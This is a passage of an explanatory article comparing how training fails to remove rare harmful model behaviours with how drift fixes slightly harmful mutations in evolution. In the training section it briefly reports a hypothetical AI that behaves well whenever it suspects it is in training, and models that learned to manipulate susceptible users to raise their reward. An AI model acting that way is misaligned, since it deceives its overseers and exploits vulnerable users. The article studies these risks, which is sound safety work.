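# Nearly neutral behaviours: why training removes rare harmful behaviour slowly or not at all

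## Why training can leave harmful behaviours in place

A nearly neutral behaviour is one that changes a machine-learning model's expected training loss so little that training neither reliably removes nor reliably favours it. The loss measures how far the model's outputs fall short of the wanted ones, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Many nearly neutral behaviours are trivial, such as a slight preference for one synonym over another. But some can injure people, which matters for AI safety because developers rely on training to remove harmful behaviour.

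The term "nearly neutral" comes from population genetics, where some mutations do so little harm that natural selection cannot reliably remove them, and they may spread through a population by chance alone. The analogy with training has limits. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classifies the usual training method as a form of cumulative selection, but reports the objection that the gradient steers the changes in a model, whereas mutations are random.

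Trained models keep faults, often in unusual situations. This is surprising because training makes a very large number of small corrections, each computed to lower the loss, so a behaviour that raises the loss should shrink until it is gone. OpenAI gives an example in *Helping people when they need it most*, where it says the safeguards in its chatbot ChatGPT work more reliably in common, short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it may offer an answer that breaks the safeguards. OpenAI attributes this to safety training that degrades as a conversation grows, though other causes are possible. Still, if the strength of the correction depends on how often a situation comes up, we should expect models to behave well on common inputs and badly on unusual ones.

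### One step of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine those probabilities. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages in which developers set the weights. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. In post-training, it learns to produce good responses, partly from examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores responses the model generates.

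The loss in pre-training is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. In reinforcement learning, the loss is the average score with its sign reversed. Both losses are averages over inputs, and most of what follows depends on this averaging.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each stating how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Computing it over all the data for every correction would cost far too much. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore uses a small random selection of examples, a batch, for each step. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the standard rule, which in slightly simplified notation is:

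new θ = θ − η · ∇L_B(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L_B for the loss on the batch B, ∇L_B for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

For example, a model might have a single parameter, currently 2.00, and train on a batch of four examples where the slopes of the loss are 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2. The average slope is 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter moves down by 0.03, to 1.97, and the average loss on the batch falls by about 0.009. The loss on the fourth example, whose slope has the opposite sign, rises by about 0.006. The step is still correct, because the update rule uses only the average slope. Real models have billions of parameters and can often improve on all four examples at once, but the rule doesn't guarantee it.

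### Three factors in the loss contribution

How much does a given behaviour add to the average? Its loss contribution is a product:

loss contribution = p × q × Δ

The first factor, p, is the exposure frequency: the share of training inputs on which the behaviour could appear. The second, q, is the chance that the model shows the behaviour on such an input. The third, Δ, is the extra loss when it does, compared with what the model would otherwise have done. The product is what training stands to gain, in average loss, from removing the behaviour altogether. Any one factor can make it tiny, as these invented figures show:

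| Behaviour | p | q | Δ | Loss contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, costly fault | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Same fault, rare input | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0000005 |
| Same fault, rare response to a common input | 0.1 | 0.000005 | 1 | 0.0000005 |
| Frequent fault that costs almost nothing | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.00001 | 0.0000005 |

If the model's average loss is 2, removing the first fault lowers it by 2.5 per cent, while removing any of the others lowers it by one part in four million. The value of the product at which a behaviour becomes nearly neutral depends on how long training lasts and how much randomness the batches introduce.

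*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the second factor directly. It defines the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that a sampled output shows a given behaviour, and estimates it by sampling the same query many times. Many queries had small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, often below 0.01. These included queries designed to extract dangerous instructions, which the model refused on most attempts, so a single refusal gives little information about q.

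OpenAI has published figures that cover the first two factors together for conversations with people in mental distress. It estimates that about 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as heise online's *ChatGPT* reports. Before an update in October 2025, GPT-5 handled only 27 per cent of such conversations as OpenAI wanted. Multiplying 0.0001 by 0.73 gives 73 faulty responses per million messages. That is probably far too high. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the company built the tests behind the error rate around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the results do not represent ordinary traffic. The 0.01 per cent also describes messages in use, and the share in the training data may be quite different.

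OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to teach the model to recognise distress. After the update, the rate of desired responses was 92 per cent. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports an overall reduction in undesired responses of 65 to 80 per cent. So the model could learn the better behaviour once training concentrated on it. This fits the explanation that earlier training corrected the behaviour only weakly better than the explanation that the model was incapable of responding well, though a change in what OpenAI counted as a good response may have contributed to the improvement.

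### Loss is not harm

The third factor, Δ, measures how much a behaviour worsens the training objective, which can differ greatly from how much it harms people. Suppose a text contains the word "large", and the model divides its probability evenly between "large" and "big". The loss on that token is 0.69. The loss is the same if the text gives a safe dose of a medicine and the model divides its probability evenly between that dose and a lethal one. A response that injures someone may worsen the objective no more than a clumsy sentence does, or even less, because a clumsy sentence can go wrong at several tokens and a dosage at only one.

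*Paritok-4B* (2026) reports the same mismatch for a useful behaviour, in a small model trained to shorten the material that coding agents read. The model's most valuable action is to delete a whole segment, but a deletion is only about 10 tokens of target text, while a kept segment is about 200. Deletions made up about 30 per cent of the examples but supplied only about 2 per cent of the gradient. To restore the balance, the developers multiplied the loss on deletions by 20. The model then deleted too much, and its accuracy fell to between 42 and 47 per cent, below the 59 per cent it would have reached by never deleting anything. The developers returned to the original weighting. One failed attempt on one model does not rule out reweighting in general, but it does show that increasing the loss on an important behaviour does not reliably correct the mismatch.

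Post-training can take harm into account, since a grader can give a dangerous response a very low score, which raises Δ. Safe RLHF (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) goes further by training a separate model to score harmfulness and requiring the average harm score to stay under a ceiling. But a rare output can be extremely harmful and barely change the average. If the ceiling is 0.01, an output with a harm score of 1,000 that occurs once in a million responses adds only 0.001. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) therefore describes the ceiling as often inadequate where rare, extreme outcomes matter. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of training on human preferences in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. Two models with the same average rate of preferred responses score the same under such an objective, even if one of them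 occasionally produces something catastrophic.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, produced nearly this situation in a toy experiment. They trained a small language model to avoid toxic completions of a single short prompt, once with standard reinforcement learning methods and once with a method designed to seek out bad outputs. All the resulting models earned nearly identical average rewards, but the second approach made bad outputs much less likely. The experiment used only one prompt and outputs of at most two tokens, which is far from a deployed chatbot but allowed the researchers to calculate the probability of bad outputs instead of estimating it from samples.

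Good average performance is enough when the stakes are low. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. A model may then behave badly for a while on some new kind of input, but developers can retrain it before the damage adds up. Retraining comes too late where a single decision can do serious or irreversible damage. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts from the concern that training for average performance may leave the probability of very harmful events more or less uncontrolled.

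Harm therefore has to be measured separately from the overall error rate. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades the errors of open-weight models by severity and reports how many of each grade to expect per million queries. At a threshold it labels catastrophic, the expected count ranges from about 3,000 to about 63,000, depending on the model. These errors are not rare by the standards of the table above, but an overall error rate would not have revealed them.

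### Rare in training, frequent in use

A failure that occurs once in a million requests has almost no effect on the training loss, but it will occur about a thousand times in a billion requests. The expected number of failures is the number of requests multiplied by the probability of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula to calculate expected incidents from test results. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in their expected number of failures.

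Chatterji and colleagues put traffic on ChatGPT's consumer plans at 2,627 million messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 2,600 times a day, and the 0.01 per cent of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania comes to roughly 260,000 a day. Use has grown since then, and OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026 (CTV News, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*). *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) extends the argument to agents, AI systems that act over many steps with little supervision. If a billion people run them continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure will happen repeatedly.

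Testing before release does little to catch the rare harmful behaviours that training leaves in place. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries. A test of 1,000 random queries has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur with some regularity in public use. Purpose-built methods can forecast these events from small samples to some degree.

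The loss also weights a situation by its share of the training data, while harm depends on its share of actual use. These shares can differ because people bring a chatbot problems that nobody thought to put in the training set. An input that makes up one in a million training examples may make up one in ten thousand requests. The loss would then understate its weight by a factor of a hundred, even before accounting for the severity of the harm.

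### No gradient, weak gradient and positive pressure

A harmful behaviour can survive training for three different reasons, and the loss contribution separates them.

Training puts no direct pressure on a harmful behaviour if the input that triggers it never appears in the training data. The behaviour then changes only as a side effect of training on other inputs, which use the same parameters. Rare inputs are often missing, since a post-training set of 100,000 random prompts has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing a given one-in-a-million input. The Alignment Research Center describes a more troubling case, in which a system with harmful aims behaves well whenever it suspects that it is in training. If it judges this correctly, training will not include the inputs that would trigger the harmful behaviour.

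Training pushes only weakly against a harmful behaviour when the input that triggers it is rare, or when the behaviour barely increases the loss. The effect of rarity is easiest to see in the parameters that represent individual tokens, which training corrects directly only when the token appears in the text. *TIDE* (2026) compared the rarest and most common tokens over a training run of 200 billion tokens, and estimated that the rarest receive about a millionth as much gradient signal. This figure does not apply to behaviours, which do not have their own parameters in this way, but the signal against them also depends on frequency. A weak signal is also easy to disrupt unnoticed. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that training in coarse four-bit arithmetic, which saves computation, slows the learning of rare facts in a way that the average loss curve does not show.

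When the behaviour lowers the loss, the contribution is negative, and more training of the same kind strengthens the behaviour. This can happen because post-training optimises a stand-in for what developers want, such as a learned prediction of human approval. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, stresses that when the stand-in improves, the real target may improve, stagnate or get worse, and that only measurement can show which. Horwitz and colleagues cite models that learned to identify and manipulate the small fraction of users most open to manipulation. Manipulating these users increased the reward, so the behaviour was not nearly neutral, though its rarity makes it easy to mistake for one that was. Near-neutrality explains only behaviours that training opposes too weakly or never encounters.

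## The nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution

A harmful mutation can persist if natural selection against it is weak enough. Population genetics has a formula for when this happens, which depends on the size of the population as well as on how harmful the mutation is. The nearly neutral theory, which the geneticist Tomoko Ohta proposed in 1973, applies this reasoning to DNA and holds that many differences between species began as slightly harmful mutations that spread by chance.

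### Mutation, selection, drift and fixation

DNA is a chain of four kinds of units called nucleotides. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually specifies a protein, which is a chain of amino acids. A mutation is a change in the DNA, such as the replacement of one nucleotide by another. Some replacements change an amino acid in the protein, while others, called synonymous, leave it unchanged.

A mutation normally starts in a single individual. Selection then makes it more common if its carriers leave more offspring than others, and less common if they leave fewer. The selection coefficient, s, measures this relative difference. With s = −0.001, carriers leave an average of 999 offspring for every 1,000 that non-carriers leave.

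Genetic drift is random change in how common a mutation is. In a simple model where individuals have one surviving offspring on average, about 37 per cent have none, purely by chance. Most new mutations, including useful ones, therefore disappear within a few generations. A few spread, and occasionally one reaches every member of the population. Biologists call this fixation, and the completed replacement a substitution.

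In a haploid population, such as bacteria, each individual has one copy of each gene. If there are N individuals, a new neutral mutation (one with s = 0) fixes with probability 1/N. This is because every copy of the gene in the distant future will descend from just one of today's N copies, and if no copy has an advantage, each is equally likely to be that ancestor.

### Kimura's neutral theory

In the 1960s biologists began to compare the same protein across species and count the differences. In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, Kimura (1968) averaged the results for haemoglobin and two other proteins, and found that a chain of 100 amino acids changes about once in 28 million years. It takes 300 nucleotide pairs to encode such a chain, and Kimura put the mammalian genome at about 4 billion pairs, enough for some 13 million chains. If the whole genome changes at this rate, a mammal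 population completes one substitution roughly every two years.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had estimated a rate of about one substitution every 300 generations. He reasoned that selection replaces an old version of a gene only because its carriers die early or leave fewer offspring, and a population can sustain only so many of these losses at once. Kimura calculated that no mammal species could sustain the losses needed for selection to make a substitution every two years. He concluded that most of the mutations involved must be almost neutral, so that drift could fix them with little or no such loss.

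The same idea explained why individuals within a species differ so much. In one species of fruit fly, individuals carried two different versions of about 12 per cent of the genes tested. Kimura showed that neutral mutations alone could maintain that much variety in a population of only about 2,300.

The neutral theory allows that many mutations are harmful, but assumes that selection removes them before they can become fixed. According to *Molecular Population Genetics*, the theory holds that most of the remaining variation within species, and most of the fixed differences between them, are neutral and make no difference to function.

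A weakness of Kimura's original calculation is that it extends the rate for three proteins to a whole genome, most of which does not code for proteins. By 1971 he regarded the remarkably steady rate at which each protein changes as the strongest evidence for the neutral theory. The theory predicts this steadiness. If each copy of a gene mutates at a rate μ per generation, a haploid population of size N produces Nμ new mutations per generation, and a fraction 1/N of them fix. The population size cancels, so the rate of evolution equals the rate of mutation, as Kimura later spelled out.

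### Ohta's slightly harmful mutations

That prediction is for the rate per generation. If species have similar mutation rates per generation, those that breed quickly should accumulate more changes per year. The premise has held up well. In *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?*, de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026) collected mutation rate estimates from families with sequenced genomes. Rates per generation stay within about one order of magnitude across animals whose generation times differ by up to a thousandfold.

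Synonymous changes and changes in DNA outside genes accumulate faster in species with short generations. But proteins change at roughly the same rate per year in species with short and long generations, which the neutral theory could not explain.

To solve this problem, Ohta proposed that most amino-acid substitutions are slightly harmful instead of strictly neutral. Species with long generations tend to have small populations, in which drift is stronger. A larger share of their slightly harmful mutations should therefore fix, which could make up for having fewer generations per year.

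Whether that works depends on how strongly fixation depends on population size. Kimura's formula for the probability u that a single new mutation fixes in a haploid population is:

u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

A short argument leads to it. Let x be the share of the population that carries the mutation. In each generation, selection shifts x by about s·x(1 − x), and drift adds a random change with variance of about x(1 − x)/N. When s is small, these two effects cancel in the average value of e^(−2Nsx), so that average stays constant over time. A new mutation has x = 1/N, which gives a starting value of e^(−2s). In the end the mutation has either disappeared, for a value of 1, or fixed, for a value of e^(−2Ns). The average of the two outcomes must equal the starting value:

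e^(−2s) = (1 − u) × 1 + u × e^(−2Ns)

Solving for u gives the formula. As s approaches zero, u approaches 1/N, the neutral result. The table compares harmful mutations with a neutral one in a population of the same size.

| Population size N | Selection coefficient s | 2Ns | Chance of fixation, relative to a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.00001 | −0.2 | 90% |
| 10,000 | −0.0001 | −2 | 31% |
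| 10,000 | −0.001 | −20 | 4 in 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | −0.00001 | −20 | 4 in 100 million |

The mutation in the first and last rows is equally harmful in both, but it fixes almost as often as a neutral mutation in the small population and almost never in the large one. How often a mutation fixes, relative to a neutral one, depends on the product of N and s. A harmful mutation is nearly neutral when |s| is around 1/N or less, and its chance of fixation falls roughly exponentially as |s| rises above that level. *Molecular clock in neutral protein evolution* uses the same formula to conclude that only very slightly harmful mutations can fix in populations of reasonable size.

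Two invented species show how Ohta's argument works. A small animal has a population of 100,000 and breeds every year, while a large one has a population of 10,000 and breeds every three years. Strictly neutral mutations accumulate three times as fast per year in the small animal. Per generation, mutations with s = −0.00001 fix at 31 per cent of the neutral rate in the small animal and at 90 per cent in the large one. Because the large animal's generations are three times as long, its yearly rate is 30 per cent of the small animal's neutral rate, almost the same as the small animal's 31 per cent. The numbers were chosen so that the effects of population size and generation time cancel, and real species need not match so closely. Later comparisons of mammals supported the direction of the effect, and estimated that the proportion of amino-acid changes that became fixed was about twice as high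 in primates as in rodents.

Real populations grow, shrink and breed unevenly, which violates the formula's assumptions. Biologists therefore replace N in the exponent with the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. Ne can be far smaller than the number of living individuals.

### The balance between harm and repair

Kimura's formula describes one mutation at a time. Over a very long period, a population will fix some harmful mutations and later fix others that undo the damage. In 2005 Guy Sella and Aaron Hirsh worked out where this process settles. If mutation is equally likely in every direction, the probability of finding the population in a state i, where fitness (reproductive success) is w_i, is proportional to a power of that fitness:

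P(i) ∝ w_i^ν = e^(ν · ln w_i)

In the haploid model used above, ν is 2(N − 1), or about twice the population size. Mendez, Fritsche and colleagues (2010) explain the parallel with physics in *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations*. In the Boltzmann distribution, the probability that a physical system at temperature T is in a state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T). In Sella and Hirsh's result, the logarithm of fitness corresponds to −E and population size corresponds to 1/T. A small population, like a hot system, spends much of its time in states other than the best one.

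In the simplest case, a gene has two versions, one fitter than the other by s. A change to the fitter version is e^(2(N−1)s) times as likely to fix as the reverse change. In a population of N = 10,000 with s = 0.0001, this ratio is 7.4, so the population has the worse version about 12 per cent of the time. That share of time rises to 45 per cent if s = 0.00001 and falls to about two in a billion if s = 0.001.

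There are usually more ways to damage a gene than to repair it. If mutation produces the worse version ten times as often as it restores the better one, the 12 per cent rises to 58 per cent. Mendez and colleagues call the general form of this effect mutational entropy. In their model of protein evolution, it tends to make proteins less stable, selection counteracts it, and larger populations end up with more stable proteins. This balance may explain why natural proteins are only marginally stable, since a further gain in stability would bring too small an advantage for selection to fix it.

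The result assumes that at most one new mutation competes with the existing version at a time. Mendez and colleagues note that this assumption fails in large populations, even for a single gene. The result also assumes a constant environment, according to Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022) in *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life*.

### Slightly harmful mutations in hominids

If Ohta was right, species with small populations should carry harmful substitutions that similar species with large populations have avoided. Keightley, Lercher and Eyre-Walker (2005), in *Evidence for Widespread Degradation of Gene Control Regions in Hominid Genomes*, looked for such substitutions by comparing humans and chimpanzees with mice and rats. Effective population size is typically estimated at 10,000 to 30,000 for humans and chimpanzees, and Keightley and colleagues estimated it at 450,000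 to 810,000 for the house mouse.

They focused on the DNA next to genes, which contains many of the sequences that control when a gene is active. For 1,000 human genes, they counted the differences between human and chimpanzee in this DNA and compared the count with the number expected from nearby DNA that they assumed to be neutral. A shortfall shows that selection has removed mutations. In the 2,000 nucleotides before the start of each gene, the shortfall was 17 per cent between mouse and rat, but only 0.2 per cent between human and chimpanzee, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Selection had apparently protected these regions in rodents but not in hominids (here, humans and chimpanzees).

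The estimate of about 140,000 harmful mutations follows from these differences. The calculation assumes 25,000 genes, each with 4,000 nucleotides of control region before the gene and in its first intron (a non-coding stretch inside the gene). It multiplies the total number of these nucleotides by 0.17, the extra share of mutations that selection removes in rodents, and by 0.006, the share of nucleotides that changed on each lineage since humans and chimpanzees separated. The result is 102,000. The same calculation for 2,000 nucleotides after each gene, with 0.12 in place of 0.17, adds 36,000, for a total of 138,000 each in humans and chimpanzees.

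The total depends on the assumption that a given mutation is equally harmful in a mouse and in a human. It also depends on the number of genes, and later counts, which are nearer 20,000, would lower the total to about 110,000. The contrast between rodents and hominids looks more secure. Keightley and colleagues calculated that sequencing errors would hide only about a tenth of any protection. Rapid adaptation could also have masked it, but they found no sign of that in a separate set of 305 human genes. They then tested whether gene activity had changed unusually fast in hominids, as it should have if control regions had decayed. In brain and liver tissue it had changed 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as in mice, relative to the change in neutral DNA.

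Each of these mutations does little harm, with a selection coefficient below about 0.0001. In the protein-coding parts of genes, where mutations often do more damage, the researchers estimated that only about 6 per cent of mutations were harmful enough for selection to remove in rodents but not in hominids. Harmful mutations can also accumulate without causing steady decline. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* simulated a population of 20,000 in which a much smaller number of beneficial mutations with larger effects made up for the damage.

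Bacteria that live inside the cells of other organisms have small effective populations because only a few pass from one host to the next. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* reports that selection against harmful changes is weaker throughout their genomes. Mendez and colleagues cite studies in which the proteins of such bacteria were less stable than those of free-living relatives. They also cite laboratory experiments in which repeatedly reducing the population size of viruses and bacteria lowered their fitness.

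Some comparisons have found no effect. *Does effective population size affect rates of molecular evolution* examined mitochondrial genes in pairs of bee species, each a host and its parasite, and concluded that population size probably did not influence the rate of evolution. However, a rate alone is hard to interpret, because evolution can speed up both in small populations, which fix more harmful mutations, and in large ones, which produce more beneficial mutations for selection to spread.

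### The drift barrier

Ohta's argument also implies a limit on how far selection can improve a trait. The geneticist Michael Lynch called this limit the drift barrier and used it to explain why organisms still make errors when they copy their DNA. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection should favour more accurate copying. But as copying improves, there are fewer errors left to prevent, so each further improvement brings a smaller advantage. Once that advantage falls below about 1/Ne, drift prevents selection from improving copying any further.

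Species with large effective populations should therefore have lower mutation rates, and over wide evolutionary distances they do. De Manuel and colleagues report that rates per generation are two to three orders of magnitude lower in single-celled organisms with huge populations than in vertebrates with much smaller ones.

The pattern is much less clear within animals, because their mutation rates per generation are so similar. One possible explanation is that some mutations that impair DNA copying or repair cause extra errors each year rather than each generation. These mutations would do more harm per generation in long-lived species, which also tend to have small populations, so stronger selection would offset the stronger drift. De Manuel and colleagues find this plausible, but they also consider the possibility that greater accuracy has disadvantages of its own and selection favours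 an intermediate mutation rate.

Wei, Ho and colleagues (*Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, 2022) tested the drift barrier directly. They grew 22 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* for 1,000 days and regularly moved a fraction of each to fresh food. They varied this fraction among the populations they moved daily, which created effective population sizes of about 1,300, 7.5 million and 2.5 billion. Some populations started with normal DNA repair and others with a defect that made their mutation rate about 70 times higher.

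In populations with normal repair, the mutation rate rose by half at the smallest population size and by about a third at the middle size, but did not increase significantly at the largest, as the drift barrier predicts. Populations with defective repair generally evolved lower mutation rates, which also fits, because a very high rate does enough harm for selection to act even in a small population. But the rate fell by 42 per cent at the smallest size and only 17 per cent at the middle size, whereas weaker selection in small populations would suggest a larger fall at the middle size.

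One result needs an explanation other than drift. When the researchers supplied fresh food every ten days, the mutation rate in populations with normal repair rose about 120-fold on average. It did not rise nearly as much when they supplied food every 100 days, although conditions were harsher and the populations were probably smaller. Wei and colleagues suggest that high mutation rates spread along with the beneficial mutations they helped produce. A harmful trait can therefore become common by being associated with something useful, as well as through drift.

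### Genes that organisms rarely use

Genes that matter only in certain conditions are the closest biological case to behaviours that appear only on rare inputs. If a mutation has a selection coefficient s when the gene is used, and the gene is used in a fraction c of individuals or generations, the average selection on the mutation is about c × s. A fairly harmful mutation can therefore be nearly neutral if the gene is rarely used.

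For example, a mutation with s = −0.001 almost never fixes in a population of 10,000 if the gene is always in use. If the gene matters in one generation out of ten, the average s is −0.0001, and the mutation fixes at 31 per cent of the neutral rate. If the gene matters in one generation out of a hundred, the mutation fixes at 90 per cent of the neutral rate. The harm to an organism that needs the gene is the same in all three cases.

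The averaging works only if s is small and the population meets the relevant condition many times before the mutation could fix. It fails for a mutation that kills every carrier in one generation out of a thousand, because the first such generation removes the mutation completely, even though the average effect is only −0.001. If the condition instead affects one individual in a thousand at any time, the mutation is not removed all at once, and the average is a good approximation even if the harm to that individual is severe.

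The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* provides a natural test. It lives in soil as separate cells, which feed and divide for many generations. When food runs out, the cells gather into a slug and then build a stalk topped with spores. The cells that form the stalk die. Genes active only in this social stage therefore go unused for many generations at a time.

de Oliveira, Castillo Morales and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe*, compared the genomes of 67 wild strains. They identified 1,650 genes with more than 90 per cent of their activity in the social stage. These genes varied more between strains than other genes did, and had changed faster since the ancestors of the main group separated from a distant Mexican strain. They also contained more obviously damaging mutations. In 79 of them, at least one strain had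 a mutation that cuts the protein short, while random samples of the same size would usually include between 46 and 72 such genes.

Conflict between strains, rather than weak selection, could have explained the results. When unrelated strains form a slug together, they compete over which cells become spores, and an arms race between cheats and defenders can speed up evolution or preserve variety. De Oliveira and colleagues tested for both effects. An arms race should leave many genes with signs of beneficial substitutions, but social genes had fewer than expected. Selection for variety should keep competing versions of a gene at intermediate frequencies, but the researchers found no excess of such versions.

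The extra variation remained when the researchers looked only at highly active genes, or only at genes whose activity had stayed the same over long periods of evolution. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the genes were unimportant even during the social stage. The extra variation also appeared in genes that showed no activity at any stage in the data and are presumably needed in other conditions, which makes rare use a better explanation than anything specific to social life. The researchers call the effect the Red King process, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who sleeps through most of the book. The evidence supports the direction of the effect, but the study did not test whether selection weakens in exact proportion to use, because it sorted genes by the stage in which they are active and not by how often that stage occurs.

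Selection is also weak against a mutation that does harm only late in life, because it affects only the individuals that survive that long. If one in ten reaches that age, selection against the mutation is at most a tenth as strong as it would be if everyone did. The biologist Peter Medawar used this reasoning to explain why bodies deteriorate with age.

In *Molecular evolution and the decline of purifying selection with age*, Cheng and Kirkpatrick (2021) looked for the effect in humans, mice, fruit flies and malaria mosquitoes. (Purifying selection removes harmful mutations.) They measured whether each gene became more or less active over a lifetime, and compared this with the rate at which it had accumulated amino-acid changes relative to synonymous ones. In all four species, genes that were most active late in life had accumulated relatively more amino-acid changes. These genes also had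 relatively more amino-acid variation within the species, by 12 per cent in humans and by more than 125 per cent in mosquitoes. Using a simple model, they estimated that Ne·s was lower for late-acting genes in all four species, and significantly lower in three.

The age at which a gene is active explains at most 6 per cent of the variation in relative substitution rates between genes. Cheng and Kirkpatrick point out that this is still at least as large as the effect of lying on a sex chromosome, which biologists consider important. The effect of age on substitution rates was much stronger in the insects than in the mammals. This may be because selection is already inefficient in the mammals' smaller populations, so weakening it further changes less, but four species are too few to test that explanation.

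Other processes may contribute. Early-acting and late-acting genes tend to do different jobs, and selection may be stronger on some jobs than on others. Some mutations are helpful early in life and harmful later. *Epigenetic clocks and programmatic aging* describes such trade-offs as a major cause of ageing. Selection favours these mutations for their early benefit, so they are not nearly neutral, even though their late harm looks much like that of nearly neutral mutations.

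### Does evolution only look neutral?

Proponents of the neutral and nearly neutral theories infer weak selection mainly from patterns in genomes. In *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*, Song, Chen, Shen and Zhang (2025) argue that strong selection can produce the same patterns if it keeps changing direction.

They began with deep mutational scanning experiments, in which researchers make many versions of a gene, each with a different mutation, and measure how well organisms with each version grow. In data that included 21 genes, about 1 per cent of the mutations that changed an amino acid were beneficial.

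That is a surprisingly large number, because beneficial mutations fix much more often than neutral ones. In a population of 10 million, the effective size that the researchers used for yeast, Kimura's formula gives a mutation with s = 0.001 a 0.2 per cent chance of fixation, compared with one in 10 million for a neutral mutation. If 1 per cent of mutations were this beneficial and the rest were neutral, beneficial substitutions would outnumber neutral ones by about 200 to 1. Song and colleagues estimate that beneficial substitutions should make up about 99 per cent of the total. Yet in comparisons between species, amino-acid changes are almost always rarer than synonymous ones, relative to the number of possible changes of each kind. This suggests that selection mostly removes amino-acid changes.

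The proposed explanation is that a mutation that helps in one environment often does harm in another, which biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy. A beneficial mutation starts to spread, but the environment changes before the mutation becomes fixed, and selection then removes it. Neutral mutations are unaffected by these changes, so they make up most substitutions, and the genome shows little trace of the population's constant adaptation.

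The researchers tested the idea by growing yeast for 800 generations, either in a constant environment or in one that kept changing between ten growth media. They repeated the comparison with ten different sets of media. As the model predicts, beneficial substitutions were generally a smaller share of all substitutions in the changing environments. The difference was statistically significant in only five of the ten sets individually, but it was clearer when the researchers combined them. *Antagonistic pleiotropy conceals molecular adaptations in changing environments* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) describes an earlier, smaller experiment that tried only two changing environments and detected the effect in one.

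In reviews that the journal published, one reviewer pointed out that the 21 genes were all non-essential. Mutations in essential genes are more often lethal, so leaving essential genes out could exaggerate the share of beneficial mutations. Song and colleagues replied that fewer than 20 per cent of genes in yeast and *E. coli* are essential, so including them would lower the predicted rate of amino-acid substitution by at most a fifth, whereas the predicted rate was thousands of times too high. The same reviewer worried that many of the benefits were too small to distinguish from measurement error. The researchers repeated the analysis with stricter statistical thresholds, and also with a tenth as many beneficial mutations, and reached the same conclusion.

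Another reviewer objected that laboratory conditions are highly artificial, so nobody knows how common beneficial mutations are in nature. Song and colleagues agreed and discuss the problem at length in the paper, but the yeast experiment cannot settle it, since it took place in the laboratory too. They also acknowledged that the experiment tested their own model and that their case against the neutral theory depends on the mutation data.

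In his signed review, the evolutionary biologist Olivier Tenaillon questioned how new the idea was and pointed out that it depends on how fast environments change. If they change slowly, beneficial mutations have time to fix, and if they change very quickly, selection responds only to the average. He also doubted the researchers' suggestion that the model matters more for multicellular organisms than for microbes, arguing that a long-lived body already averages over many conditions. The reviewers who had asked for changes were largely satisfied with the revised paper. *Deep mutational scans clarify the record of evolution* (2025), a commentary in the same journal, describes the apparent contradiction as reconciled.

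In an alternative model for gut bacteria, beneficial mutations fix but leave little trace because later mutations reverse them when conditions change back. Song and colleagues reply that exact reversals are too unlikely except in very large populations. The nearly neutral theory also predicts some beneficial mutations, because each harmful substitution creates an opportunity for repair. In Sella and Hirsh's equilibrium, repairs are as frequent as new damage. But these repairs have effects of around 1/Ne, too small to account for the benefits in the yeast calculation above.

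The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of the neutral-looking pattern in genomes comes from weak selection and how much from selection that changes direction. Neither side denies that drift can fix harmful mutations when selection is weak enough. In Song and colleagues' own simulations, smaller populations and weaker selection increased the share of harmful substitutions, as Ohta's theory predicts.

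## How much gradient a rare input supplies

The gradient against a behaviour that appears only on rare inputs is weak for much the same reason as selection on a rarely used gene. If a share p of the training inputs are of some rare kind and the rest are common, the expected loss is

L = (1 − p) · L_common + p · L_rare

where L_common and L_rare are the average losses on common and rare inputs. Slopes add up in the same way as losses, so

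∇L = (1 − p) · ∇L_common + p · ∇L_rare

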